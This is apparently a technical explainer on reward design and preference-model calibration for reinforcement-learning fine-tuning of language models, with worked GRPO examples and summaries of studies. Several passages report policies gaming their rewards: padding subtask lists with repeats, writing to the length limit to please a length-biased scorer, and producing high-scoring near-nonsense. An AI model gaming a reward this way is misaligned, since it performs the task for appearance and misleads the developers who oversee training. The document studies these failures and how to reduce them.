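$$R(x,y)=w_p\,p(x,y)+w_v\,v(x,y)+w_l\,l(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $p$ is the preference score (raw or bounded), $v$ is a verifiable reward such as an answer check, $l$ is a term for length or format, and each $w$ is a weight that the developer sets. The last term is the KL penalty. PPO implementations usually charge it as part of the reward, as here. GRPO normally computes advantages from the other terms and subtracts the penalty afterwards, which changes how strongly it restrains the policy.

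The task-decomposition system of Zhao and colleagues uses a simple sum of this kind. It adds a bounded preference score for the list of subtasks to a computed reward for how much the list improves a search for the right software tools. On tools absent from training, the search scored 82.7 out of 100 when the policy had trained on both terms, 78.6 without the preference term and 77.3 without the computed one. With the computed reward alone, the policy padded its lists with repeated subtasks, which helped the search on tools seen in training but generalized poorly to new ones.

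### A group of four completions

Suppose the prompt is "A jacket costs £48 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? Answer in under 100 words." The right answer is £60. The developer cares most about correctness, so the answer check has a weight of 1, the raw preference score 0.5 and the length check 0.2. GRPO samples four completions:

| Completion | Preference score | Answer check | Length check | Total | Advantage |
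|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, brief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | −0.75 |
| B: right, too long | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.19 |
| C: wrong, too long, polished | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.69 |
| D: wrong, brief | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | −0.75 |

The mean total is 2.1 and the standard deviation is 0.53. The update makes the polished wrong answer more likely and both right answers less likely, although correctness has twice the weight of preference.

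A reward component's influence on the advantages depends on its weight times its standard deviation within the group. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.87, so their influence is 0.94. The answer check has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an influence of 0.5, and the length check has an influence of 0.1. The developer set the weights as if the components had equal standard deviations.

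Bounding the preference term helps here. If the term is a sigmoid centred on a reference score of 3, the four scores become 0.12, 0.27, 0.95 and 0.50. The totals are then 1.26, 1.13, 0.48 and 0.45, and the advantages are 1.16, 0.82, −0.96 and −1.03, so both right answers have positive advantages.

However, the spreads differ from prompt to prompt. If all four completions were correct and within the limit, both checks would have zero spread and the preference score alone would determine the update. Its weight would then make no difference, because weights of 0.5 and 0.005 produce the same advantages after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A small weight therefore limits the preference model's influence only on prompts where another component also varies.

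### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO's advantages stay the same if a developer adds a constant to every reward or multiplies them all by a positive constant. For example, rescaling a sigmoid's output from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) has no effect on the advantages.

Bounding still matters because it isn't a linear change. With the PAR formula and a reference score of 1, the raw scores of −2, 0, 3 and 12 from the bounding examples give advantages of −1.25, −0.70, 0.83 and 1.12. The update now encourages the completion that scored 3, whose advantage on the raw scores was −0.05.

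When all the rewards in a group are near the sigmoid's upper limit, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the differences that the sigmoid had nearly erased. Rewards of 0.9990, 0.9991, 0.9993 and 0.9994 give advantages of −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, the same as rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This accidentally provides some protection, since a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the first set of advantages by about 39%.

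Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two completions, the advantages depend only on which reward is higher. The better completion gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards are 0.51 and 0.50 or 5 and −5.

The division also changes the effective KL weight. In a very large group, the policy maximizes the expected reward divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of rewards for that prompt, minus the penalty. Taking out the factor of $1/\sigma$ gives

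$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\sigma}-\beta\,D=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\sigma\,D\Big)$$

where $D$ is the penalty before weighting. The real price of moving away from the starting model is $\beta\sigma$, which is lowest on the prompts where the rewards are almost identical. With $\beta=0.04$, a default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from a widely used library, and the saturated rewards above, the effective weight is about 0.000006.

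They also show that GRPO's usual penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. The best policy therefore doesn't follow the exponential formula for standard RLHF, and the limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ on how far a bounded reward can move the policy no longer applies. Using the ordinary KL divergence and not dividing rewards by their standard deviation would restore the standard objective.

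Some recent recipes, including Dr. GRPO (a modified version of GRPO) and DeepSeek-V3.2, drop the division by the standard deviation (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*). This was meant to correct a bias in how much prompts of different difficulty count. With a reward of 0 or 1, a single right answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. When half the answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it.

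Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, leave out the division for a different reason. Their reward is a probability, and they want to keep its scale in the update. The four saturated rewards then have advantages between −0.0002 and 0.0002, so the group contributes almost nothing to the update, which is the purpose of bounding the reward.

Dropping the division does not fix the jacket example. The advantages for the raw weighted sum become −0.4, −0.1, 0.9 and −0.4, so the wrong answer still has the highest advantage.

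### Normalizing each component separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues propose computing an advantage for each component before adding them. Their method, GDPO, uses

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is component $k$ of completion $i$'s reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. A second normalization over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add components. Without it, some of their runs failed to converge.

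In the jacket example, the preference scores become −1.07, −0.53, 1.60 and 0, and each check becomes 1 or −1. With the original weights, the sums are 0.67, 0.53, −0.40 and −0.80. The right answers get the highest sums even with the raw preference score, because every component now has the same spread and the weights have the effect the developer intended.

Separate normalization also preserves differences that a plain sum loses. Suppose a group has two completions, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks, and one completion fails both. GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other completion passes one check or both, but GDPO makes them twice as large when it passes both.

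The main test with unequal components trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools. Its correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and its format reward was 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs, in per cent:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The zero suggests that dropping the division is risky when a reward has several parts. A plausible explanation, which Liu, Dong and colleagues did not test, is that under standard GRPO the model learns format mainly from groups whose completions are equally correct. The division scales up the small format differences in those groups to match the reward differences in other groups. Without it, the correctness reward dominates because it has a wider range.

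GDPO's tests all used rewards computed by a program. A preference model's score almost always varies a little between completions, which raises a further problem. If the four jacket completions had preference scores between 0.9990 and 0.9994, those differences would barely affect a plain sum whenever the answer check varied. GDPO would scale them up to the same spread as the answer check on every prompt. Normalizing each reward separately therefore suits preference scores whose small differences are meaningful, but they probably aren't meaningful near the top of a sigmoid.

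Other papers have adopted the method. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses a weighted version to train a policy that searches for information.

### Making one reward depend on another

Changing a reward's weight sometimes has little effect, even when the components have equal spread, because one reward is much easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. At either weight, the policy quickly learned to meet the limit, which reduced its accuracy somewhat.

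They then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were overlong. AIME has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gain is tentative, but the increase in overlong answers is large enough to show that the new condition changed how the policy balanced correctness and length.

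Meta trained its 2023 Llama 2 chat models with two preference models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used a gate to choose between their scores. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was a known safety risk or if the safety score fell below a threshold. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. A high helpfulness score therefore could not offset a safety score below the threshold.

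*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gates a learned score with a syntax check. Code that fails the check gets 0, and valid code gets $\ln(1+e^{r})$, where $r$ is the raw score. This formula is always positive, so every valid program scores above every broken one. A valid program with a raw score of −3, which would otherwise score below a broken one, gets about 0.05.

A 14-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward averaged 43.4 on four coding benchmarks, compared with 39.1 when trained on unit tests. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 38.6 with this reward, 37.0 with unit tests, and only 29.3 with a general-purpose Skywork preference model. The gains can't all be attributed to the gate, because the scoring model also had better training data. Zhu and colleagues trained it on earlier solutions by a policy of the same kind, labelled by whether they passed every test. They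 also included correct-looking solutions to the wrong problem as negative examples, which penalizes the scoring model for ignoring the prompt.

Adding the log-sigmoids of the margins, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed alongside the centred log-sigmoid, is a softer way to make every component count. Suppose one completion beats its references by 8 points on helpfulness but loses by 4 on safety, while another beats them by 1 on each. Adding the raw margins gives 4 and 2, which favours the less safe completion, whereas adding their log-sigmoids gives −4.02 and −0.63, which favours the balanced one.

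The sum of log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the product of the two preference probabilities, here 0.018 and 0.53. If the two judgements are independent, this product is the probability that a completion beats the reference in both. An answer check doesn't fit this formula directly because a failed check scores 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A developer would have to replace the 0 with a small probability, such as 0.01, and the value chosen determines how much a failed check lowers the reward.

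### Preference scores within groups that a checker has sorted

A strict gate gives no guidance when every completion fails. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe a method, HERO, that uses a checker to separate right answers from wrong ones and a learned score to rank the completions within each set. For each completion, let $s$ be its position between the lowest score in its set (0) and the highest (1). The reward is

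$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-a+2a\,s & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ 1-b+2b\,s & \text{if the checker accepts it}\end{cases}$$

With $a=b=0.05$, wrong answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and right answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The jacket completions get rewards of 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05, which give advantages of 0.90, 1.09, −0.90 and −1.09, so the polished wrong answer ranks above only the other wrong answer.

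If all four completions fail, their rewards lie within 0.1 of each other, but dividing by the standard deviation scales the differences back up, so the learned score alone determines the update for that prompt. HERO relies on this because checkers reject many correct answers. On 750 answers to problems selected as hard to check, the best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the correct answers and another accepted 39%. AceMath, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics, accepted 92% at a low threshold, but it also accepted 46% of the wrong answers.

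Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward separately and with the combination. The figures are average test accuracy in per cent:

| Reward | Easy-to-check training: easy tests | Easy-to-check training: hard tests | Hard-to-check training: easy tests | Hard-to-check training: hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath score | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
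| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

The combination had the best result in every column, but Tao and colleagues report that simply blending the two signals tended to destabilize training. Most of the 9-point gain on hard tests came from a set of 250 problems, where accuracy rose from 61% to 73%, which is probably more than chance. Replacing AceMath with a version ten times as large made little difference, which suggests that a smaller scoring model is enough when it only has to rank within a set.

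HERO also gives prompts a weight between 0.5 and 2, based on how much the learned scores vary. Tao and colleagues write this weight as a multiplier on the reward, but standard GRPO would cancel it when it divides by the standard deviation. The weight can have an effect only if it multiplies the advantage instead or the training code omits the division. On the 250-problem set, accuracy was 73.2% with the weighting and 69.4% without it, a difference small enough to be noise.

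Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a related idea on problems that their policy mostly failed before training. They gave full reward for a correct answer and partial credit for how far a failed solution got before its first error. The policy scored 75.7% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.3% when the answer check was the only reward. They treat differences of this size as inconclusive, so the benefit of grading failures may depend heavily on the checker and the task.

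### PrefBERT, a small encoder as the reward

Few experiments use a small bidirectional cross-encoder as the main reward for a language model. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses PrefBERT, a version of ModernBERT with 150 million parameters. PrefBERT compares a completion with a reference answer, does not take the prompt as input, and returns a score bounded by a sigmoid.

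The preference model was trained with the squared-error loss for ratings on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference answer, another answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5. GRPO was then run with four sampled answers per prompt, using prompts from three collections: questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, general instructions, and requests for longer texts.

The comparison included three other rewards. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference answer, and BERTScore compares the answer's word vectors with the reference's. GRM-llama-3B, a left-to-right preference model with 3 billion parameters, scores an answer given the prompt and needs no reference answer. Each reward was used to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5, and people rated answers to 150 of the prompts on the same scale.

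| Policy | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Fine-tuned on the reference answers | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| Untrained 72B | 4.13 | 3.61 | 220 |

GPT-4 rated PrefBERT as equal to a preference model with 20 times as many parameters. But human raters scored the policy trained with the larger model well below the untrained model. Within 60 training steps, that policy had learned to write up to the length limit. GPT-4 evidently gave higher scores to long answers, as the preference model did.

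The human ratings are weaker evidence for PrefBERT's own gain. The four raters also wrote the paper, though they did not see which model had written which answer. The published numbers are also inconsistent. PrefBERT's policy has an overall rating of 3.36 but averages 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three collections, and an overall average can't be lower than all of its parts. If 3.36 is right, the lead over ROUGE-L is only 0.05. PrefBERT has a clearer lead in the share of answers rated 4 or higher, at 51%, against 42% for ROUGE-L and 38% for the untrained model, but its overall share has the same inconsistency.

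PrefBERT had a reference answer for every prompt and GRM-llama-3B had none, so the experiment doesn't show that small encoders make better rewards than large decoders. A reference of normal length probably discourages very long answers by itself. The policy trained with PrefBERT also used Markdown in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training. The raters often found the formatted answers more readable, so this may be an improvement, but PrefBERT can't detect whether a user asked for plain text.

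### What laboratories use now

Verifiable rewards have replaced preference models as the standard for mathematics and code. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when training DeepSeek-R1 to reason, because these models make training more expensive and policies exploit them. For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, several leading laboratories now use language models that write out a judgement.

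The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model itself, with voting, to give feedback on open-ended questions. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also summarize three later pipelines. By their account, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a judge and follows a rubric (a written list of criteria). Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a similar form of self-criticism, comparing pairs of completions against rubrics. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no evidence in these reports that the judges' scores are calibrated.

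Judges of this kind take a lot of compute because they generate text for every completion they assess. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a system that writes research reports, estimates that scoring one report against a full rubric would take dozens of calls to a large language model. The developers instead trained a dedicated rubric judge on a stronger model's scores and explanations. They also gave no credit for partly satisfied criteria, to avoid rewarding the policy for poor work.

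Developers still use preference models where they think a rubric would miss too much. The health company Sword Health trains a counselling model on the scores of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to psychologists' preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue that a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, while comparisons can capture qualities that are hard to describe. Their total reward is the preference score minus 0.5 for each undesirable behaviour that a separate judge finds. The list of behaviours changes during training. They compute advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, so the spread of scores in a group doesn't affect the size of each penalty.

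A reward model that scores each solution in one pass can work about as well as checking answers against a key. Agnihotri and Kapoor added a small trained output layer to a 27-billion-parameter language model, which takes a problem and a solution together and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Used as the only reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, it raised accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards improved accuracy by less than one point. On the hardest training problems, the learned reward did 1.2 points worse than the answer key, a difference within the noise, and its probabilities were too high.

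## Overconfidence when prompts or completions differ from the training data

The learned reward that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested gave probabilities that were too high on the hardest problems. Preference models can make the same mistake on text unlike their training data. A model can rank two completions correctly and still give that ranking far too high a probability.

### Confidence and expected calibration error

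A preference model's confidence in a comparison is the probability it gives to the completion it ranks higher:

$$c=\frac{\max(e^{r_1},e^{r_2})}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(|m|)$$

If two completions get raw scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the margin is 0.8, so the confidence is 0.69. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because the higher-ranked completion always gets at least half of the probability. A model is calibrated if it correctly ranks 69% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.69, and likewise at every other confidence level.

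No single pair can show whether a model is calibrated, since each ranking is simply right or wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts pairs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar c_k-a_k\big|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of pairs in bin $k$, $n$ is the total number of pairs, $\bar c_k$ is the bin's mean confidence and $a_k$ is its accuracy. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) uses ten bins of equal width from 0 to 1. Except for exact ties, a preference model's predictions can only fall in the upper five bins.

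Suppose a model makes ten predictions:

| Confidence range | Pairs | Mean confidence | Ranked correctly | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is $0.2\times0.45+0.4\times0.25+0.4\times0.20=0.27$. Overall, mean confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.70. The difference is only 0.09 because the underconfident bin partly cancels the overconfident ones. The ECE can't be smaller than this difference. The ECE tends to be too high on small samples. With two pairs in a bin, the accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap.

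A model can have a low ECE without being useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a model that always gives the overall success rate as its probability has an ECE of 0. They rely more on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A model that is right on 70% of pairs and always gives 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.21. Another model might give 0.9 on half of the pairs and 0.5 on the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. Its accuracy and ECE are the same, but its Brier score is 0.17 because its confidence separates easy pairs from hard ones.

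Balashankar and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean converting a raw score into a rank among the starting model's completions. This rank can be exact even if the preference model's probabilities are badly wrong.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues ran an early direct test of how unfamiliar text affects a preference model's confidence. They used OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, a bidirectional cross-encoder, on OpenAI's summary comparisons, where each prompt is a text and the two completions are summaries of it. They machine-translated the prompts, the completions or both into French, German or Spanish. The table shows percentages averaged over the three languages.

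| Prompts | Completions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 | 86.8 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 | 81.1 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 | 85.7 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 | 84.2 |

The last column is the highest mean confidence that is consistent with each row's figures. It equals the actual mean confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin, which is likely but can't be confirmed from the averages.

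The accuracy on English text is close to the 71.5% that OpenAssistant reports for its own validation data. Even on English text, the ECE is 14.5%, as one would expect from a loss that keeps widening the margins. Translating the completions lowered accuracy by almost 7 points but apparently lowered confidence by only about 1 point, so the overconfidence grew. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points and confidence by nearly 6, which improved calibration because the model had been too confident to begin with.

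The three languages gave similar results. With translated completions, accuracy ranged from 65.2% to 66.4% and ECE from 19.2% to 20.5%. The translation software may have caused some of the loss in accuracy, since it could add an error to the better summary or remove a difference between the two summaries.

For finer control, LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the text. Each word had a set chance of a random change, which could delete it, replace it or insert a random word. They repeated this ten times with different changes. At 25%, a sentence about whether a relationship can be fixed gains words such as "juryman" and "trombidiid", but a reader can still follow it. At 75%, little of the meaning remains.

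Scrambling the completions slightly reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the ECE rose. With heavier scrambling, confidence also fell quickly and caught up with accuracy, and the ECE ended below its level on clean English. This good calibration has little practical value because when both completions are random words, neither is better, and a model with 50% accuracy and 52% confidence has an ECE of only 2%.

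Scrambling the prompts had much less effect. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. No one can check whether a summary is accurate without the original text, so a model that keeps much of its accuracy after losing that text must be ranking largely on the summaries alone. The smaller drop is therefore not evidence of robustness, and it fits the large prompt-free margins that Mao and colleagues found in left-to-right models.

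The results on translated text resembled those when each word had about a 15% chance of being changed, so translation was a fairly mild shift for this model. LeVine and colleagues suspect that pre-training on several languages had taught the model to represent them similarly, but they did not test this.

The study covers one model and one task. It does not claim that random word changes represent any real shift, and it notes that the original preference labels may no longer hold for heavily scrambled text. It leaves changes of style and subject to future work, although these are the changes a policy is most likely to make during training. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

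### Why mild shift matters most in reinforcement learning

A policy begins as a copy of the starting model and changes only slightly with each update, so for much of a training run its completions differ only a little from those that people compared. LeVine and colleagues found that calibration was worst at these small differences, where the text is still similar enough to the training data to get confident scores but the rankings are already less reliable.

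Their reassuring result for extreme shift probably doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. The policy learns to write whatever the preference model scores highly, whereas random changes to text aren't selected for high scores. Fu and colleagues' collapsed policies wrote near-nonsense that scored highly, and the preference model would rank such a completion above an ordinary one with high confidence.

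Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a frozen preference model should get worse as the policy changes. Training finds the weights with the lowest average loss on pairs from the starting model. If no setting of the weights reproduces people's preferences exactly, training pushes the errors towards text that the starting model rarely writes. Later in the run, the policy may write such text often. A different setting of the weights would then fit its completions better, but training on more comparisons from the starting model would not find it.

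In one toy problem, a policy chooses points on a plane, the true reward is a hilly surface, and the preference model is a tiny network with four hidden units. The preference model's accuracy on pairs of points drawn from the current policy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then declined. Such a small network can't represent the surface well, so the example probably exaggerates how fast a large preference model would fail. The example also measures accuracy, not confidence.

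Testing on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data won't reveal the problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones, and finds that they could look successful on the dataset their training pairs came from and still fail on other preference datasets. Its evidence suggests that fine-tuning had replaced general features of the original language model with ones specific to the training data.

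### Measurements on the policy's own completions

The most direct evidence comes from scoring a policy's completions during training and checking the scores against the truth. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this for mathematics, using an answer key. Their paper is a company's study of its own product, a judge that scores one solution at a time. The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) therefore measures something different from that of a Bradley-Terry model, whose confidence is about which of two completions is better.

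For comparison, they used the language model underlying the judge, without the company's extra training, and took its probabilities for the answer options "correct" and "incorrect" as the score. Both judges had the same prompt and the same calibration data. They scored 25,600 completions each, all written by the policies they were training:

| Measure | Company's judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
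| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Both judges were underconfident by a fairly steady amount over 100 training steps. A scoring model therefore doesn't always become overconfident as the policy trains.

The result reversed when the policy trained only on problems that it had mostly failed before. The company's judge gave its answers a mean probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct, and the judge's expected calibration error was 0.11. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge classified just 65% of the correct answers as correct.

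A change in the share of correct answers could explain both results. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the judges on 1,024 answers written by four other models, of which 36% were correct. Suppose that correct answers look the same in both sets, and that wrong answers do too. By Bayes' rule, moving from 36% correct to 17% correct should multiply the odds of correctness by

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64}=0.36$$

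A probability of 0.50 should then become 0.27, but a judge with fixed calibration does not make this adjustment, so its estimate is too high. On the full set of problems, its estimates would instead be too low, because the policy was probably right much more often than 36% of the time, having already solved 72% of a standard test before training.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports a similar pattern for process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will succeed. The reward models overestimated this chance when weaker language models wrote the solutions, and more so on harder problems. Their estimates don't account for the language model's ability, so the same opening steps get the same estimate regardless of which model has to finish the solution.

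Preference models can also favour completions from particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) compares the win rates that a Skywork preference model gave to 24 language models with the win rates expected from people's votes, and finds that the preference model overvalued some of them. A correction fitted with only two language models also improved agreement with people on others. If such a bias adds the same amount to the score of every completion from a policy, GRPO removes it. But the bias would still mislead a developer who judges progress by comparing the policy's average score with another model's.

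### Temperature and Platt rescaling

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to divide every margin by a constant called the temperature, so that the preference probability becomes $\sigma(m/T)$. A developer chooses $T$ to minimise the loss on held-out comparisons. If a model always has a confidence of 0.95 but ranks only 70% of pairs correctly, its margins are all 2.94 and should be 0.85, so $T$ is about 3.5. Dividing by $T$ does not change the order of the completions.

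A temperature that calibrates a model on familiar text may not calibrate it elsewhere. A rough calculation from LeVine and colleagues' averages illustrates this. It treats every pair in a condition as if it had the highest mean confidence in the table. On English text, a temperature of about 2 would lower the confidence from 86.8% to 72.3%, which matches the accuracy. With translated completions, the same temperature would give a confidence of about 71% against an accuracy of 65.7%, so the model would be overconfident. With translated prompts, it would give about 68% against an accuracy of 70.3%, so the model would be slightly underconfident.

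Platt rescaling computes $\sigma(a s+b)$ from a score $s$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. For pairs, where $s$ is a margin, $b$ should be zero because swapping the two completions has to turn a probability of $p$ into $1-p$. Platt rescaling is then the same as temperature scaling with $a=1/T$. For single completions, $b$ matters because it corrects the overall level.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single raw score from a Bradley-Terry model needs a correction of this kind before we can treat it as a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the error with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter preference model. On answers whose correctness they could check, the sigmoid of the raw score predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455.

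Fitting Platt's constants on 100 labelled answers reduced that ECE to 0.073, but a correct answer still outscored a wrong one only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. The same Skywork model ranked 95% of the pairs correctly on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired completions, with an ECE of 0.022 after fitting. Its training data were preferences between completions, so judging whether a single answer is correct is partly a different task.

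Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested whether constants fitted on mathematics work on other subjects. The table gives the ECE before and after applying them.

| Subject | Company's judge, before | After | Ordinary judge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
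| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

On every subject, the mathematics fit helped the company's judge and hurt the ordinary judge. For the company's judge, $a$ was close to 1, so the fit mostly lowered all the scores by the same amount. For the ordinary judge, the fit also compressed the scores, which evidently didn't work for the other subjects.

Code remained difficult for both. Answers that the company's judge scored above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time, perhaps because a model that can't run a program will miss some of the cases where the program fails. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers lowered the expected calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

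A hundred labels is few enough that a developer could refit the constants several times during a training run. Each refit would need labels for the policy's current completions, and people would have to supply them if there were no answer key.

### Detecting unfamiliar text with the energy score

Another response is to detect unfamiliar text and distrust the scores it gets. LeVine and colleagues adapted a measure from image and text classification called the energy score. For a pair of completions it is

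$$S=-\log\big(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}\big)$$

A classifier's outputs tend to be large for inputs that resemble its training examples. Energy falls as these outputs rise, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. LeVine and colleagues compute energy from the preference model's raw scores instead of a classifier's outputs.

AUROC, the measure of detection, is the chance that a translated pair has a higher energy score than an English one. Guessing gives 50%. The energy score reached 63% when only the prompts were in another language, 73% when only the completions were, and 77% when both were. It worked better on heavily scrambled text, and better than using low confidence as the warning sign.

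These are weak results for a safeguard. Assuming the reported error rate has its usual definition, a threshold that accepts 95% of the English pairs also accepts 60% of the pairs with both parts translated and about 71% of those with one part translated.

The energy score also depends on the absolute level of the raw scores, which, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, comparisons don't determine. Adding a constant $c$ to both scores doesn't affect the training loss, but it changes the energy from $S$ to $S-c$. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 have an energy of −1.57, and scores of 4.2 and 3.4 have an energy of −4.57, although both pairs give the same training loss.

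The energy score beat confidence in this experiment, so the level evidently carried some information. This may be because every prompt asked for a summary, so the offsets between prompts were small. In a run that mixes conversation, code and mathematics, the offsets could easily be larger than any effect of unfamiliarity.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it trains the policy to raise scores, and higher scores lower the energy. Suppose a reference completion scores 1 and the policy's completion rises from 1 to 12 as the policy learns to exploit the preference model. The energy of the pair falls from −1.69 to −12.0, so the detector would class the policy's completion as more familiar than ordinary text. LeVine and colleagues did not test completions from a policy in training. A detector could also flag unusually low energies, but it would then flag real improvements too.

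Other detectors replace the single model's score with another signal. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement among several preference models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far a completion's internal representation is from those of the starting model's completions, relative to how much those vary.

### Miscalibration and misranking

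A preference model can get the size of a margin wrong (miscalibration) or its sign wrong (misranking), and the two errors often occur together. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) converted the scores of RewardBench 2 models into probabilities that each of four completions was the best. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but ranking the models by calibration did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

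*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) found that two models that seemed equally good at picking the best completion had very different effects on training. Each model scores a coding agent's attempt to fix a software fault by the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the attempt succeeded. Using model A to pick the best of several attempts raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and using model B raised it by 4.5. With A as the reward, the agent improved smoothly during reinforcement learning, but B made training collapse.

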